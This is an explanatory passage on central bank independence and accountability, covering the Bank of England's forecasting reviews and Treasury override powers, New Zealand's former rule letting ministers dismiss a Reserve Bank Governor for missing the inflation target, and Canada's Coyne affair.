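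One recommendation concerned incrementalism, the habit of adjusting the last forecast slightly instead of asking whether it was wrong from the start. Pill gave MPs figures in February 2026 that show how this can mislead. In the summer of 2024 the Bank's regional agents expected 2025 pay settlements of about 3%, within a range of 2% to 4%. By autumn they expected about 3.5%, and early in 2025 their survey of employers pointed to 3.7%. The outcome was 3.9%. None of these changes was alarming on its own, but all were upward and they added up to almost a percentage point.

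The economist David Stockton warned the Bank about this before Bernanke did. In 2012 he reviewed the MPC's forecasting and found that its process had few mechanisms that could prompt a fundamental rethink. A weakness can persist after an outside review identifies it, especially if nobody checks whether it has been fixed.

The Bank now checks its forecasts more systematically, and it published its first Forecast Evaluation Report in January 2026. Deputy Governor Clare Lombardelli had told MPs the previous September that the Bank could find no systematic bias in its growth forecasts, and Bailey added that in the last ten quarters its errors had gone one way six times and the other way four times. Ten quarters are too few to show whether the forecasts are biased. Even if each quarter's error had a 70% chance of going in one particular direction, six or fewer of the ten would go that way about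 35% of the time.

The MPC has also made more use of scenarios. In April 2026 it published three for energy prices, and Dhingra told MPs that she did not know how to put probabilities on them. Publishing scenarios is more honest than giving a precise forecast in the middle of a war, but it also makes the MPC harder to hold to account, because inflation can follow very different paths and still match one of them.

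### The Lords report and the 2026 inquiry

The Bank had chosen Bernanke to review its forecasting. In their report of November 2023, the peers considered the wider question of who examines the Bank on the public's behalf. They wanted the Bank to remain independent. Outside its reserve power, the government cannot challenge a rate decision without undermining that independence, so the task falls to Parliament. The Bank's responsibilities had grown since 1997 and, in the peers' view, scrutiny had not kept pace. They warned of a "democratic deficit" that could erode confidence in the Bank. Confidence was already low in August 2023, when people dissatisfied with how the Bank set interest rates outnumbered the satisfied by 21 percentage points in a survey. Before the pandemic, the satisfied had led by about 30 points.

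The peers did not think the Bank's Independent Evaluation Office could fill the gap. The office is part of the Bank and draws its staff from there, and the Bank's Court commissions its work. Howard Davies, a former Deputy Governor, could not recall seeing anything it had produced.

They recommended that the Treasury publish each annual remit in draft so that Parliament could debate it. They also recommended that Parliament review the Bank's remit, operations and performance every five years, with help from expert staff. Using expert staff would meet Wolf's complaint about expertise, but the review would exclude individual policy decisions, making it hard to answer Baldwin's question about the worst ones.

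In his January 2024 reply, Bailey welcomed the report, particularly its support for independence (Bailey (2024), in *Economic Affairs Committee report*). In the Lords debate that May, the government's minister called an independent central bank the best way to achieve price stability and restated the Treasury's commitment to it (Parallel Parliament). During the inquiry, Andrew Griffith, then a Treasury minister, had defended the existing scrutiny of the remit, saying that the letters were public and MPs could question the Chancellor about them. The economist David Aikman told the inquiry that Parliament had not given the letters the attention they deserved. Both can be right, since Parliament may have had the opportunity to scrutinise the letters and not used it.

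John Nugée, a former Bank official, goes further in *High time to reassess the Bank of England's independence*, an article for the central-banking think tank OMFIF. He calls for a full public inquiry into the inflation of 2021 to 2023. He regards Bernanke's findings as largely technical, and asks what political remedy young families have when higher mortgage rates upend their finances. More expert hearings would not give them one, because they could still vote only against the government that sets the target and not the people who set the rate.

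The Treasury Committee opened its own inquiry on 24 September 2026, to mark 30 years of the Bank's independence. The committee is asking whether the Bank has exceeded its remit or become too independent of the government, and whether ministers or Parliament have undermined its independence. It is also examining the MPC's range of views, the effect of the changes made since Bernanke's review, and whether the right mechanisms exist to protect the Bank and hold it accountable, including over appointments (Treasury Committee). The inquiry covers much of what the peers wanted from a five-yearly review, but MPs are not obliged to repeat it in 2031.

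Written evidence was due by 6 November, and the Bank's submission, which includes its views on open letters, came out on 2 December. The Treasury Committee has not yet reported. It can recommend changes to the system, but, as the Bank noted in its evidence, ministers and Parliament decide whether to make them.

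## The UK Treasury's power to direct the Bank of England

MPs can't change an interest-rate decision, but section 19 of the Bank of England Act 1998 lets the Treasury give the Bank directions on monetary policy in an emergency. No government has used this reserve power. Even without an emergency, ministers have influence because they write the remit, choose most members of the MPC and insure the Bank's bond purchases against loss.

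### How section 19 works

Before giving a direction, the Treasury must consult the Governor, who cannot veto it. The Treasury must also be satisfied that the direction is required "in the public interest and by extreme economic circumstances". The requirement of extreme economic circumstances is harder to meet, since a minister can nearly always argue that cheaper borrowing is in the public interest.

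The Treasury gives the direction in an order, a form of law that ministers make themselves. The order can change the Act's rules on the MPC where the direction makes that necessary, for example by freeing the committee from procedures that would slow it in a crisis. It can take effect at once, and the Treasury lays it before Parliament afterwards. It lapses unless the Commons and the Lords both approve it within 28 days, and even if they do, it expires three months after the Treasury made it.

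While the order is in force, section 11 of the Act has no effect. That section sets the Bank's objectives, which are to keep prices stable and, subject to that, to support the government's economic policy. The 2% target would also lose its legal basis, because the Treasury defines price stability "for the purposes of section 11".

The MPC's role in the meantime would depend on the direction. If the Treasury gave the Bank a different objective, such as protecting employment, the committee could still set interest rates to meet it. Salib and Ghazaleh point out that if the Treasury instead ordered a rate of 2%, the committee might have nothing left to decide.

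Suspending section 11 might also limit what ministers could order. British law generally bars the Bank from financing the government's deficit directly. One exception covers action in pursuit of the section 11 objectives, but a government short of money arguably could not rely on that exception while section 11 was suspended. A separate exception lets the Bank buy government bonds from investors, so a direction to do that would probably be lawful.

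### A summer order

The 28 days exclude any time when Parliament is dissolved or prorogued (formally closed between sessions), or when either House is adjourned for more than four days. Weekends therefore count, but recesses don't. The three-month limit has no such exclusion.

Suppose the Treasury makes an order on Monday 19 July 2027. If Parliament sat all summer, the 28 days would run out at the end of 15 August. But suppose both Houses take roughly their usual summer recess and then a break for the party conferences.

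| Dates in 2027 | Parliament | Days that count | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 to 22 July | Sitting | 4 | 4 |
| 23 July to 31 August | Adjourned for 40 days | 0 | 4 |
| 1 to 16 September | Sitting | 16 | 20 |
| 17 September to 10 October | Adjourned for 24 days | 0 | 20 |
| 11 to 18 October | Sitting | 8 | 28 |

The 28th day is 18 October, also the last day of the three months, so the order could run its full term without a vote in either House. An order made during a long sitting period would need approval within four weeks.

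The Earl of Home, a Conservative peer, saw part of this problem when the Lords debated the bill in March 1998. He proposed cutting the 28 days to 14 because he feared that a government could cover a summer recess with a string of orders. The minister, Lord McIntosh, replied that recess days did not count towards the limit, so nobody need fear "anything being different" when the Houses were away (Hansard, 1998). But this exclusion makes Home's problem worse, because a government would need only one order to cover the recess.

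The Act does not require a ministerial statement or a parliamentary hearing when the Treasury issues an order, but ministers would still face questions. McIntosh said he could not conceive of a government staying silent about its reasons, and promised that a statement would accompany any order. The Treasury Committee has said it would expect to take urgent evidence from the Chancellor and the Governor.

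### What counts as extreme

The Act does not define "extreme economic circumstances", and ministers in 1997 and 1998 did not want it to. McIntosh told peers that such events cannot be predicted or defined. He confirmed that the phrase covers financial crises, and said a collapse of Britain's financial services industry could qualify.

Opposition MPs had already asked the responsible Treasury minister to go through the major economic events of the previous 25 years. She didn't think that Black Wednesday in 1992, when Britain was forced out of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, would have met the test. She said the Gulf War might have, because of its effect on oil supplies. They also asked about 1976, when Britain had to borrow from the International Monetary Fund, and she replied only that it was an interesting point.

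These answers suggest that the threshold for using the power is high but inconsistent. By the reasoning about the Gulf War, the disruption to shipping through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 might have been enough to justify using it, although inflation was only 3.3% in March.

Section 19 also does not mention the inflation target. Inflation of 11.1% in October 2022 did not in itself give the Treasury any power over interest rates, and the Treasury could in principle issue a direction when inflation was exactly 2%. The override therefore differs from the open letter, which a miss triggers automatically. A Chancellor who thought the MPC had performed badly for years could not use section 19 unless the economy was also in an emergency.

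Lord Peston, an economist and Labour peer, doubted that the power would be needed even in a depression, because he expected the MPC to respond sensibly without being overruled. By that reasoning, the power would be useful only if an extreme event occurred and the Treasury disagreed with the committee about what to do.

### Repeat orders and the courts

Nothing in section 19 prevents the Treasury from making a second order when the first expires. Home said so in the 1998 debate, and McIntosh did not contradict him. The Interpretation Act 1978 supports this reading, since under it ministers can use a statutory power more than once unless the statute indicates otherwise.

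An opponent could argue that the three-month limit shows that intention, and that a chain of identical orders would defeat it. No court has had to decide the question. Each new order is probably valid if the Treasury consults the Governor again, is satisfied afresh that both tests are met, and lays the order before Parliament. Each order also starts a new 28-day period for parliamentary approval, so outside a recess a government would have to win repeated votes in both Houses to keep control of interest rates for a year.

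Salib and Ghazaleh expect that a court would be slow to replace the Treasury's judgement with its own. The legal question is whether the Treasury was "satisfied" that circumstances were extreme, which ministers can defend more easily than a claim that circumstances really were extreme. Salib and Ghazaleh offer a possible benchmark from insurance regulation, which tests firms against a shock expected once in 200 years, but a court would not have to adopt it.

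The courts could still hear some challenges under the ordinary principles of judicial review. A judge could check that the Treasury had consulted the Governor and that the direction concerned monetary policy. A judge could also strike down an order if no reasonable minister could have thought the circumstances extreme, for example if the economy was growing steadily and an election was near. But a contested case could easily last longer than the order, which expires after three months.

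### The older power of 1946

Section 19 replaced a much broader power. When the Labour government nationalised the Bank in 1946, it gave the Treasury a general power to direct the Bank "in the public interest". The Chancellor at the time praised the Act for its "minimum of legal rigmarole". The power required no emergency, had no time limit and gave Parliament no vote.

The 1998 Act inserted the words "except in relation to monetary policy" into the 1946 power, and later legislation excluded the supervision of individual banks from it. The rest of the power is still in force. During the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, Alistair Darling, then Chancellor, asked officials whether he could use the power to make the Bank lend more freely to the markets.

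Skinner and Salib (2020), in *Executive Override of Central Banks*, identify two more Treasury powers to direct the Bank, one to make it comply with international obligations and one for crises that put public money at risk. They judge all four powers by a standard from Paul Tucker, a former Deputy Governor, who thinks an override is compatible with independence if it is transparent, open to scrutiny by the legislature, bound by clear criteria and rarely used. They find that three of the powers meet this standard reasonably well and that the 1946 power meets it least well, though the Treasury has been restrained in using it. Their verdict on section 19 seems a little generous about clear criteria, given that ministers struggled to say which past crises would have qualified.

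### Has any government threatened to use it?

There is no evidence that ministers considered section 19 during the financial crisis. The evidence is less clear for the Covid-19 pandemic. In May 2021 Dominic Cummings, the Prime Minister's former chief adviser, told MPs about conversations in March 2020 on what would happen if investors refused to lend to the government. By his account, officials had said that the government would "have to find emergency powers" to make the Bank buy its debt.

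Two weeks later, Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor, denied that he or Treasury officials had attended meetings on the potential use of the power. Eight days before Cummings spoke, Governor Andrew Bailey had told peers that he had not heard anyone discuss it and that suspending price stability would be "a catastrophic mistake".

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Cummings described a worry about a bond-market crisis, with emergency powers as a last resort, and people can discuss that without planning to issue an order. None of the three described a threat to the Bank, and the Treasury had little reason to make one because the Bank was already buying government bonds on a huge scale.

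The Treasury's non-use of the power since 1998 suggests some restraint, because those 28 years included a banking crisis and a pandemic, either of which a willing government could have called extreme. If only a once-in-200-years shock met the test, non-use would be weak evidence of restraint, since the chance of no such shock in 28 years would be 0.995²⁸, or about 87%.

### Is independence a charade?

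Richard Murphy, an accountant and campaigner, thinks the power matters even though nobody uses it. In *Why the Bank of England's independence is just a charade* (Tax Research UK, 2015), he argues that the Bank is independent only so long as it does what the Treasury wants, because ministers can suspend its independence at any time. He says this is why the Bank has always complied.

Susanne Lohmann's model partly supports Murphy's argument, because its central bank adjusts policy to avoid an override. But in the model, the threat of an override affects policy only when shocks are large, whereas Murphy claims that the Bank always gives way.

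To direct the Bank on interest rates, the Chancellor would have to declare an economic emergency, overrule the Governor in public and defend the decision in both Houses, and the order would last only three months. Interest rates take time to affect the economy, so a brief cut would do little. While the order was in force, the Bank would have no duty to keep prices stable. Investors might well demand higher interest on government bonds as a result, so a cut meant to save the government money could raise its borrowing costs.

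Skinner and Salib suggest that a narrow, public override may protect independence better than having none. US law gives the Treasury no comparable power over the Federal Reserve's monetary policy, yet presidents have put heavy private and public pressure on its chairs. President Nixon was recorded in 1971 telling Arthur Burns to "kick 'em in the rump a little", meaning the committee that sets interest rates. But a formal power doesn't rule out private pressure, and two countries are too few to show which arrangement works better. Salib is a lawyer at the Bank of England, though he wrote in a personal capacity.

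The Bank's decisions count against the charade claim, at least in its strong form. Higher interest rates make government debt more expensive, which gives the Treasury a reason to dislike them. Salib and Ghazaleh find little evidence that this has held the Bank back, since it raised rates repeatedly after the pandemic, to roughly their level before the financial crisis. It raised them again in November 2026. Murphy could reply that the Treasury privately wanted these rises, which would be hard to disprove.

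Ministers may also prefer not to have control. In October 2022, as mortgage costs soared, the Cabinet minister Thérèse Coffey was among those telling interviewers that the Bank set interest rates. In *The government can set interest rates* (Tax Research UK, 2022), Murphy objected that section 19 gave the Treasury power to intervene, and that millions of unaffordable mortgages surely amounted to an emergency. He may have been right about the law, but the episode fits better with the view that the Treasury is glad to be able to blame the Bank than with the view that it secretly runs it.

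Even without section 19, a government with a majority could pass a new Act to take back control of interest rates, so the Bank's independence has always been conditional in this sense. Section 19 lets ministers act faster, but it requires them to justify themselves in public and sets them a deadline.

### The remit and appointments

A Chancellor who wanted looser monetary policy could get it more easily by raising the inflation target than by directing the Bank. Under section 12 of the Act, the Treasury sets the target by written notice. It must lay a copy before Parliament, but Parliament doesn't vote on it. A Chancellor could therefore raise the target from 2% to 4% without an emergency, and the change wouldn't expire after three months. The MPC would then have a legal duty to pursue the new target. Investors would react badly to this too, which is probably the main reason no Chancellor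 has tried it.

Smaller changes attract less attention. In March 2021 the Chancellor added the transition to a net zero economy to the description of government policy that the MPC must support, subject to price stability. In May the Bank published options for making its corporate bond purchases greener. Lastra (2025) warns that broadening a central bank's mandate during a crisis brings the bank closer to the political agenda.

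The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which guards against financial crises, receives more specific instructions. In HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026), the Chancellor asked it in October to "target improving access to home ownership" without harming financial stability, and to consider how its limits on large mortgages could help. He also said he expected further proposals from its review of bank capital rules. The Chancellor could send the MPC a similar letter about mortgage rates without meeting any emergency test, though it would cause an outcry.

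Ministers can also influence the Bank through appointments, though more slowly. They choose the MPC's four external members and recommend the Governor and Deputy Governors to the Crown, so they pick eight of the committee's nine members. The Governor appoints the ninth, the Chief Economist, after consulting the Chancellor. The Bank of England Act 1998, as amended, also lets the Treasury add or remove a Deputy Governor's post by order, after consulting the Governor.

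A government could use these powers to build, over time, a committee that shared its views. But the external members must have relevant knowledge or experience, and the Chancellor would have to wait for vacancies. Rodgers puts the terms of the Governor and Deputy Governors at five years, and the terms end at different times.

### The indemnity for bond purchases

From 2009 the Bank created money to buy government bonds, known as gilts, to push down long-term interest rates. It holds them in a subsidiary called the Asset Purchase Facility. The Treasury has indemnified the facility from the start, as the Governor noted in a letter of 5 May 2026 (Bank of England (2026)), so taxpayers bear its losses. The facility loses money when the Bank sells gilts for less than it paid, or when the interest the Bank pays on the money it created exceeds the income from the gilts.

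The Bank says the indemnity frees the MPC to think only about inflation, not about profit or loss. But Murphy argues in Tax Research UK's *The reality of central bank independence* (2015) that if the Treasury was taking the risk, it must have made the decision to buy bonds.

His case is stronger here than with section 19, because the Chancellor sets the facility's maximum size. Under an agreement of February 2022, described in HM Treasury's *Letter from the Chancellor of the Exchequer to the Governor* (2026), the Treasury and the Bank lower the maximum every six months as the holdings shrink. Those holdings fell from a peak of £894.9 billion in January 2022 to £555 billion in November 2025 (HM Treasury (2025)). In November 2026 the Chancellor cut the maximum again, from £524.9 billion to £482.4 billion. EconoTimes' *U.K. Cuts Bank of England Asset Purchase Facility Ceiling to £482.4 Billion*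 (2026) reports that the new maximum equalled the facility's holdings at the time.

With no room under the ceiling, the MPC could not expand the programme in a new crisis without the Chancellor's agreement, which it does not need to change interest rates. But the indemnity let the Treasury refuse new purchases, not order them, so it does not show that the Treasury made the decision, as Murphy claims it does.

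The Treasury has less formal say over gilt sales. In her letter of November 2025, Reeves merely acknowledged the MPC's decision to cut the Bank's gilt holdings by £70 billion and noted that the Bank would sell fewer long-dated gilts. The division of decisions between the MPC and the Bank's executives was unclear enough that MPs asked for an explanation the following month, and Bailey, Lombardelli and Ramsden (2026) wrote to them about it.

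On 17 September 2026 the Bank held its interest rate and paused active gilt sales. In *How has Bank of England changed its bond sale programme?* (2026), Lyon considered the overhaul of the sales programme more important than the rate decision. The campaign group Positive Money welcomed the pause in *Bank of England pauses active QT* (2026). The Governor and the Chancellor exchanged letters that month on the sales and the facility, which the Bank published as *Exchange of letters between the Governor and the Chancellor* (2026). The pause suited the Treasury, which must cover the loss whenever the Bank sells a gilt for less than it paid, but that is not evidence that the Treasury pressed the Bank to pause.

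In May the facility held gilts only for monetary policy, but by November £120 billion of its new ceiling was for gilts that back banknotes. Financial News (2026), in *Healey lowers Bank of England gilt portfolio limit*, reports that the Bank was considering selling its remaining gilts to the government instead of the market. Because the Treasury would have to agree to buy them, it would gain a direct say in how fast the Bank unwinds its purchases, without issuing a direction.

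## New Zealand: a governor who could be dismissed for missing the target

From 1990, a Governor of the Reserve Bank of New Zealand could lose the job for missing the inflation target, whereas a Governor of the Bank of England who misses the UK target has to write a letter. The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989* made the Governor alone answerable for inflation, required the bank's board to monitor the Governor, and let the finance minister seek the Governor's removal for inadequate performance. Inflation rose above the target in 1995 and 1996, but Don Brash remained Governor until 2002.

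### One person and a written agreement

Inflation in New Zealand averaged over 12% a year from 1973 to 1985, against roughly 7% in the United States (Walsh 1996, *Accountability in Practice*). In the 1980s the government was also reforming the public sector on the principle that public bodies should answer to ministers, Parliament or taxpayers. West Germany's Bundesbank was among the most successful central banks at containing inflation, but it was not very accountable. According to *Legislating for independence* in Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, the challenge was to get low inflation from a central bank that was both independent and accountable.

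The 1989 Act gave monetary policy a single aim, price stability. Before appointing or reappointing a Governor, the minister had to agree targets with that person in writing, publish them and lay them before Parliament. This Policy Targets Agreement set an inflation range of 0 to 2%. A New Zealand Governor had therefore accepted the target as a condition of taking the job, unlike a British Governor, who can say that the Chancellor alone chose it.

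The Act also gave all the Reserve Bank's powers to the Governor personally, as the economics blog Croaking Cassandra explains in *Time for Parliament to reform the governance of the Reserve Bank* (2015). No committee set interest rates, so a Governor could not blame a decision on being outvoted by colleagues.

Speaking to central bankers in 1996, Brash called the agreement a contract. It had exceptions, known as caveats, for shocks such as a change in import prices, a rise in sales tax or an outbreak of livestock disease. The Governor could let the direct effect of such a shock push inflation out of the range, but had to stop that effect from spreading to prices in general.

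### The steps to removal

Under sections 49 and 53 of the Act, a dismissal for missing the target would have gone as follows:

1. The board kept the Governor's performance in achieving the target "under constant review".
2. If the board thought that performance inadequate, it had to tell the minister in writing, and it could recommend removal.
3. The minister decided whether the performance had been inadequate. The minister could act without a recommendation from the board.
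4. The minister advised the Governor-General, who represents the Crown, to remove the Governor.
5. The Governor-General did so by an Order in Council, a formal executive order.

Parliament had no vote at any stage. The board then recommended someone to act as Governor for up to six months.

Missing the target did not automatically lead to the Governor's dismissal, because the legal ground was inadequate performance. The board and the minister therefore had to judge whether the Governor was at fault, which they could not tell from an inflation figure alone. To help it judge, the board received the papers and advice behind interest-rate decisions and spent much of its monthly meetings reviewing them, according to a 2015 article from the Reserve Bank's *Bulletin* carried by interest.co.nz.

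The Governor could also be removed over the bank's plans, whatever past inflation had been. At least every six months the Governor had to publish a statement of how the bank intended to meet the target, and the minister could seek removal if the statement was materially inconsistent with the target. A Governor who openly planned to let inflation rise could therefore lose office before it rose, a possibility with no equivalent in Britain's open-letter system.

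### The breaches of 1995 and 1996

The official consumer price index included interest costs, so raising interest rates to lower inflation at first increased the measured rate. The Reserve Bank therefore calculated its own "underlying" inflation rate, which left out interest costs and the direct effects of some other shocks. It excluded oil prices in 1994, for example. When the official rate went above 2% in late 1994, the bank increasingly emphasized the underlying rate.

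The Governor's own staff therefore produced the number the board would use to judge the Governor. Walsh thought scepticism was reasonable at the time, but he concluded that the bank had kept its credibility because it had already brought the official rate into the range and held it there from 1991 to 1994. The underlying rate also sometimes made the bank look worse than the official rate did. By July 1996 the underlying rate was 2.3%, while the official rate had fallen to 2.0%.

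Underlying inflation first went over the limit in the year to June 1995, when it reached 2.2%. It was 2.0% in the years to September and December, according to a January 1996 speech by Brash, published by the Reserve Bank of New Zealand. Easton's *Banking on Inflation* reports that a newspaper had already suggested a breach would cast doubt on Brash's future, and that the finance minister, Bill Birch, said he would ask the board for a report.

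The rate for the year to March 1996 was 2.1%, and Birch immediately issued a press statement demanding an explanation. Brash and Sir Peter Elworthy, who chaired the bank's non-executive directors, each replied in a public letter. The directors regretted the breach and reaffirmed their commitment to the range. In a passage Walsh quotes, they added that nobody should doubt Brash's performance or his future in the job because of the breach.

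The letters explained that policies were in place to bring inflation back within the range. Brash had argued in January that some risk of a breach was inevitable, because forecasts are uncertain and monetary policy works with a long lag, and that what mattered was where the bank was aiming. He told another audience that the bank's April projections showed underlying inflation back in the middle of the range by mid-1997 (speech published by the Reserve Bank of New Zealand).

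This was a good defence of policy in 1996, but the inflation of 1995 and 1996 came largely from earlier decisions. In a speech in 2000, reproduced in Scoop's *Inflation targeting in New Zealand, 1988-2000*, Brash conceded that the bank had perhaps kept monetary conditions very easy for too long in 1993. The economy grew by an unsustainable 7.1% in the year to September 1993, and underlying inflation exceeded the ceiling less than two years later. The bank's own misjudgement therefore probably contributed to the miss. The directors could still reasonably have forgiven it, since the breach was only 0.1 percentage points and one misjudgement in a fast recovery is weak evidence that a Governor is inadequate. Inflation had also averaged 1.35% between 1992 and 1994, down from 6.9% between 1986 and 1992.

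Birch could have overruled the directors and sought Brash's removal. But monetary policy was already tight, and a successor would have inherited the same inflation. Dismissing a Governor known for bringing inflation down might also have made investors doubt that the government still wanted it low.

Brash served from September 1988 to April 2002, according to *Reserve Bank Governor* on his website, and left to enter politics. A Governor's term lasts at most five years, so a minister must have reappointed him after the breaches. The power to dismiss had led to a demand from the minister and two public letters, much like a British exchange of open letters. The threat may still have made Brash stricter about inflation in the first place. But we can't tell from a breach of a few tenths of a point what a minister would do after a miss of several points.

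### When the threat of dismissal works

Before the 1996 breach, Walsh (1995), in *Is New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 an Optimal Central Bank Contract?*, had analysed the Act as a contract between an employer, the government, and its agent, the Governor. Walsh's earlier model removed the temptation to let inflation rise by cutting the banker's pay. Dismissal is cruder, because the Governor either keeps the whole job or loses it, but Walsh argued that it can work if the threshold moves with events. In simplified form, the government should dismiss the Governor when

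π > π* + s + m

where π is measured inflation, π* is the rate the government wants, s is the extra inflation that a good central banker would allow after a shock to supply, such as a jump in oil prices, and m is the error in the price index. Suppose π* is 2%, an oil shock justifies another 0.7 points and the index overstates inflation by 0.1. The threshold is then 2.8%. A Governor who follows the best policy can be sure of staying below it, and one who adds a little inflation to please voters loses the job. The threat removes the temptation, and the government never has to carry it out.

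Walsh thought the Act had essentially this structure. The caveats in the agreement serve roughly the same purpose as s, and excluding interest costs from the index partly serves the purpose of m.

The threat of dismissal works only if the Governor values the job more than anything to be gained from higher inflation and believes the minister would use the power. The minister must also be able to observe the shocks. Otherwise the threshold can't be adjusted for them, and a competent Governor may be dismissed for bad luck.

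That risk is easy to underestimate. Suppose a Governor aims for 1% inflation, the middle of the 0 to 2% range, and shocks that nobody can measure cause inflation to vary around 1% with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Inflation will then exceed 2% in about 16% of years. If each year is independent, the chance of at least one breach in a five-year term is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. To cut the risk to about 2% a year, the Governor would have to aim for zero inflation, which would protect the Governor's job but lower the country's output. A minister who forgives misses blamed on shocks avoids this problem, but then a careless Governor can blame shocks too. Letting the Reserve Bank estimate the shocks itself gave the minister better information, but the Bank also had the most to gain from a generous estimate.

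A Governor can also meet the target by harmful means. In a small trading economy, higher interest rates push up the currency, which lowers inflation within months by making imports cheaper but also hurts exporters. New Zealand's narrow target range, applied to inflation over twelve months, probably encouraged larger swings in interest and exchange rates than the economy needed. The Act required the Governor to consider the soundness of the financial system but did not make output or employment an objective.

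In an independent review of New Zealand's monetary policy, the economist Lars Svensson found that the index the Reserve Bank used to guide policy from mid-1997 to March 1999 departed significantly from best international practice. A dismissal rule based on inflation would catch a fault like that only if the fault also pushed inflation out of its target range.

Walsh worried most about renegotiation. The minister and the Governor could change the target at any time, which gives the government an incentive to set the threshold too high. They loosened it twice. The first agreement, of March 1990, required price stability by the end of 1992. After a change of government that October, a new agreement moved the date to December 1993 (*Government Appointments and Policy Agreement*, New Zealand Gazette, 1991). After the 1996 election, a new government widened the range to 0 to 3% (recounted by the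 economist Christainsen in the *Cato Journal*). Underlying inflation of 2.3% would no longer have been a breach. But there were respectable reasons for both changes. Faster disinflation would have cost more jobs, and 0 to 2% was a very narrow range for a country so exposed to world prices.

In 1996 Walsh suggested judging the central bank by inflation forecasts, an idea he took from Svensson. This would reveal bad decisions sooner. The bank might bias its own forecasts, so he proposed checking them against private forecasts or the inflation expectations implied by bond prices.

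### Changing the objective in public

Section 12 of the Act let the government change monetary policy without finding fault with the Governor. It could order the Reserve Bank to pursue "any economic objective" other than price stability for up to twelve months, and could extend the order by up to twelve months at a time. The minister had to publish the order and lay it before Parliament as soon as practicable.

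This override was easier to use than the British Treasury's reserve power because it required neither an emergency nor a vote in Parliament. An order could also last four times as long. But the government could change only the objective, and the Governor still chose the interest rate.

The existing inflation target lapsed during an override, and the minister and the Governor had 30 days to agree new targets. If they could not agree, the minister could seek the Governor's removal. A Governor who refused to accept higher inflation for the sake of faster growth, for example, could therefore lose the job without missing any target.

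The Act also made it hard for a minister to cause a miss and then dismiss the Governor for it. The minister could direct the Reserve Bank's dealings in foreign currency, and an order to sell New Zealand dollars might push inflation up. If the Governor thought complying would make the agreed target unreachable, he could say so in writing, and the bank was excused from the target until he and the minister agreed a new one. If he thought complying would be inconsistent with price stability itself, he could refuse, and the minister could insist only by making a public order under section 12.

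### The committee and the 2021 Act

The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Monetary Policy) Amendment Act 2018*, in force by April 2019, moved interest-rate decisions from the Governor to a committee and added employment as an objective. The minister now sets the target alone, in a document called a remit, as in Britain. The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021*, whose main provisions took effect in July 2022, kept the committee and the remit. The committee has five to seven members, and the Governor and other Reserve Bank staff must form a majority.

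The minister can still seek the Governor's removal, but needs "just cause" and must consult the Attorney-General and follow the principles of natural justice. Inadequate performance in achieving the target is no longer a listed cause. The listed causes include failing to chair the committee adequately, failing to act with reasonable care and skill, and sharing in a breach of the committee's duty to set policy consistently with its objective and remit. The list is not exhaustive, so a minister might still argue that a large miss was just cause, but an argument based on the Governor's conduct would be legally safer.

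Other members can lose their seats for a breach of the committee's duty only if they agreed to a decision that materially contributed to the breach. The Act normally presumes that anyone at the meeting agreed unless they dissented, so a recorded vote against a decision offers some protection. The board still reviews the committee and each member. In July 2026 Paul Conway, the bank's chief economist, said members should be held to account for their views (interest.co.nz's *RBNZ's Paul Conway talks inflation mandate, increased transparency*).

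Section 125 retains the override, with the same twelve-month limit and scope for extensions. Before making an order, the minister must consider whether to change the remit instead, and Parliament can disallow an order. An order can now either replace price stability as the objective or add another objective alongside it.

That flexibility could soon matter because some politicians want to restore the employment objective, which Parliament removed in December 2023. The Labour Party promised in August 2026 to restore it (interest.co.nz's *Labour promises return to dual RBNZ monetary policy mandate*), and Winston Peters, who leads New Zealand First, also favours doing so (interest.co.nz's *Winston Peters may seek to regurgitate monetary policy 'dead rat'*). In November 2026 inflation was above the 2% midpoint of the target and unemployment had risen to 5.7%. Governor Anna Breman cited geopolitical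 tensions and high fuel costs as key reasons for the inflation (Xinhua's *New Zealand central bank outlines inflation outlook amid uneven recovery* (2026)). Prime Minister Christopher Luxon has made himself acting finance minister while he negotiates a coalition, which he hopes to settle by Christmas (interest.co.nz's *Luxon wants a deal done by Christmas*). Whoever takes the finance post permanently could use section 125 to add employment as an objective for a year, without waiting for a new Act.

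## Canada and Australia: override powers that have never been used

New Zealand's finance minister can change the Reserve Bank's objective but not its interest rate. Ministers in Canada and Australia can dictate monetary policy, even without an emergency or a missed target. Australia's power dates from 1959 and Canada's from 1967, and no government in either country has used it.

### The Coyne affair

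Canada's override power grew out of a dispute between James Coyne, Governor of the Bank of Canada, and John Diefenbaker's Conservative government, which took office in 1957. Canada had let its currency float since 1950, so the Bank could set interest rates to suit Canadian conditions. Under a fixed exchange rate, it would have had to follow American rates, leaving much less to dispute. Canada and the United States had similar inflation and unemployment in these years, but Siklos (2008), in *Revisiting the Coyne Affair*, finds that Canadian interest rates were higher and much more volatile.

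Coyne gave no speeches between June 1957 and October 1959, then gave 14 between November 1959 and June 1961. The law required the Bank to publish only its accounts, but he used its annual reports to warn against government deficits and excessive spending. In February 1961 he sent the finance minister, Donald Fleming, recommendations in 15 areas of economic policy, and later made them public. A group of economists outside the government had already written to Fleming in June 1960, calling for Coyne to resign. Their leader, H. Scott Gordon, accused him of overemphasising inflation and overstepping a central banker's role.

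In opposition in 1956, Fleming had said that a government could not shed responsibility for the Bank's actions, but as minister in 1961 he said that the government had "no power over the Bank of Canada" and was not responsible for what it did. Legally, the second statement was roughly right. The cabinet could disallow the Governor's veto of a decision by the Bank's directors, but ministers had no formal way to change a policy on which the Governor and directors agreed. The law didn't require the minister and the Governor to consult each other either. They wrote to each other often but never saw the need to meet and discuss how to coordinate their policies.

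The open conflict began over Coyne's pension. In February 1960 the Bank's directors had unanimously raised it from $12,000 to $25,000, which looked bad for a man who had been telling Canadians to live within their means. Coyne later called the pension an excuse. On 23 June 1961 the government introduced a one-sentence bill declaring the Governor's office vacant. The Conservatives' huge majority quickly passed it in the House of Commons, but the Liberal-controlled Senate concluded that Coyne had not violated the Bank of Canada Act and refused to pass the bill. Once cleared, he resigned in mid-July.

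The government got its new Governor, but only by attacking Coyne personally. Its bill would not have changed interest rates or settled who was responsible for them.

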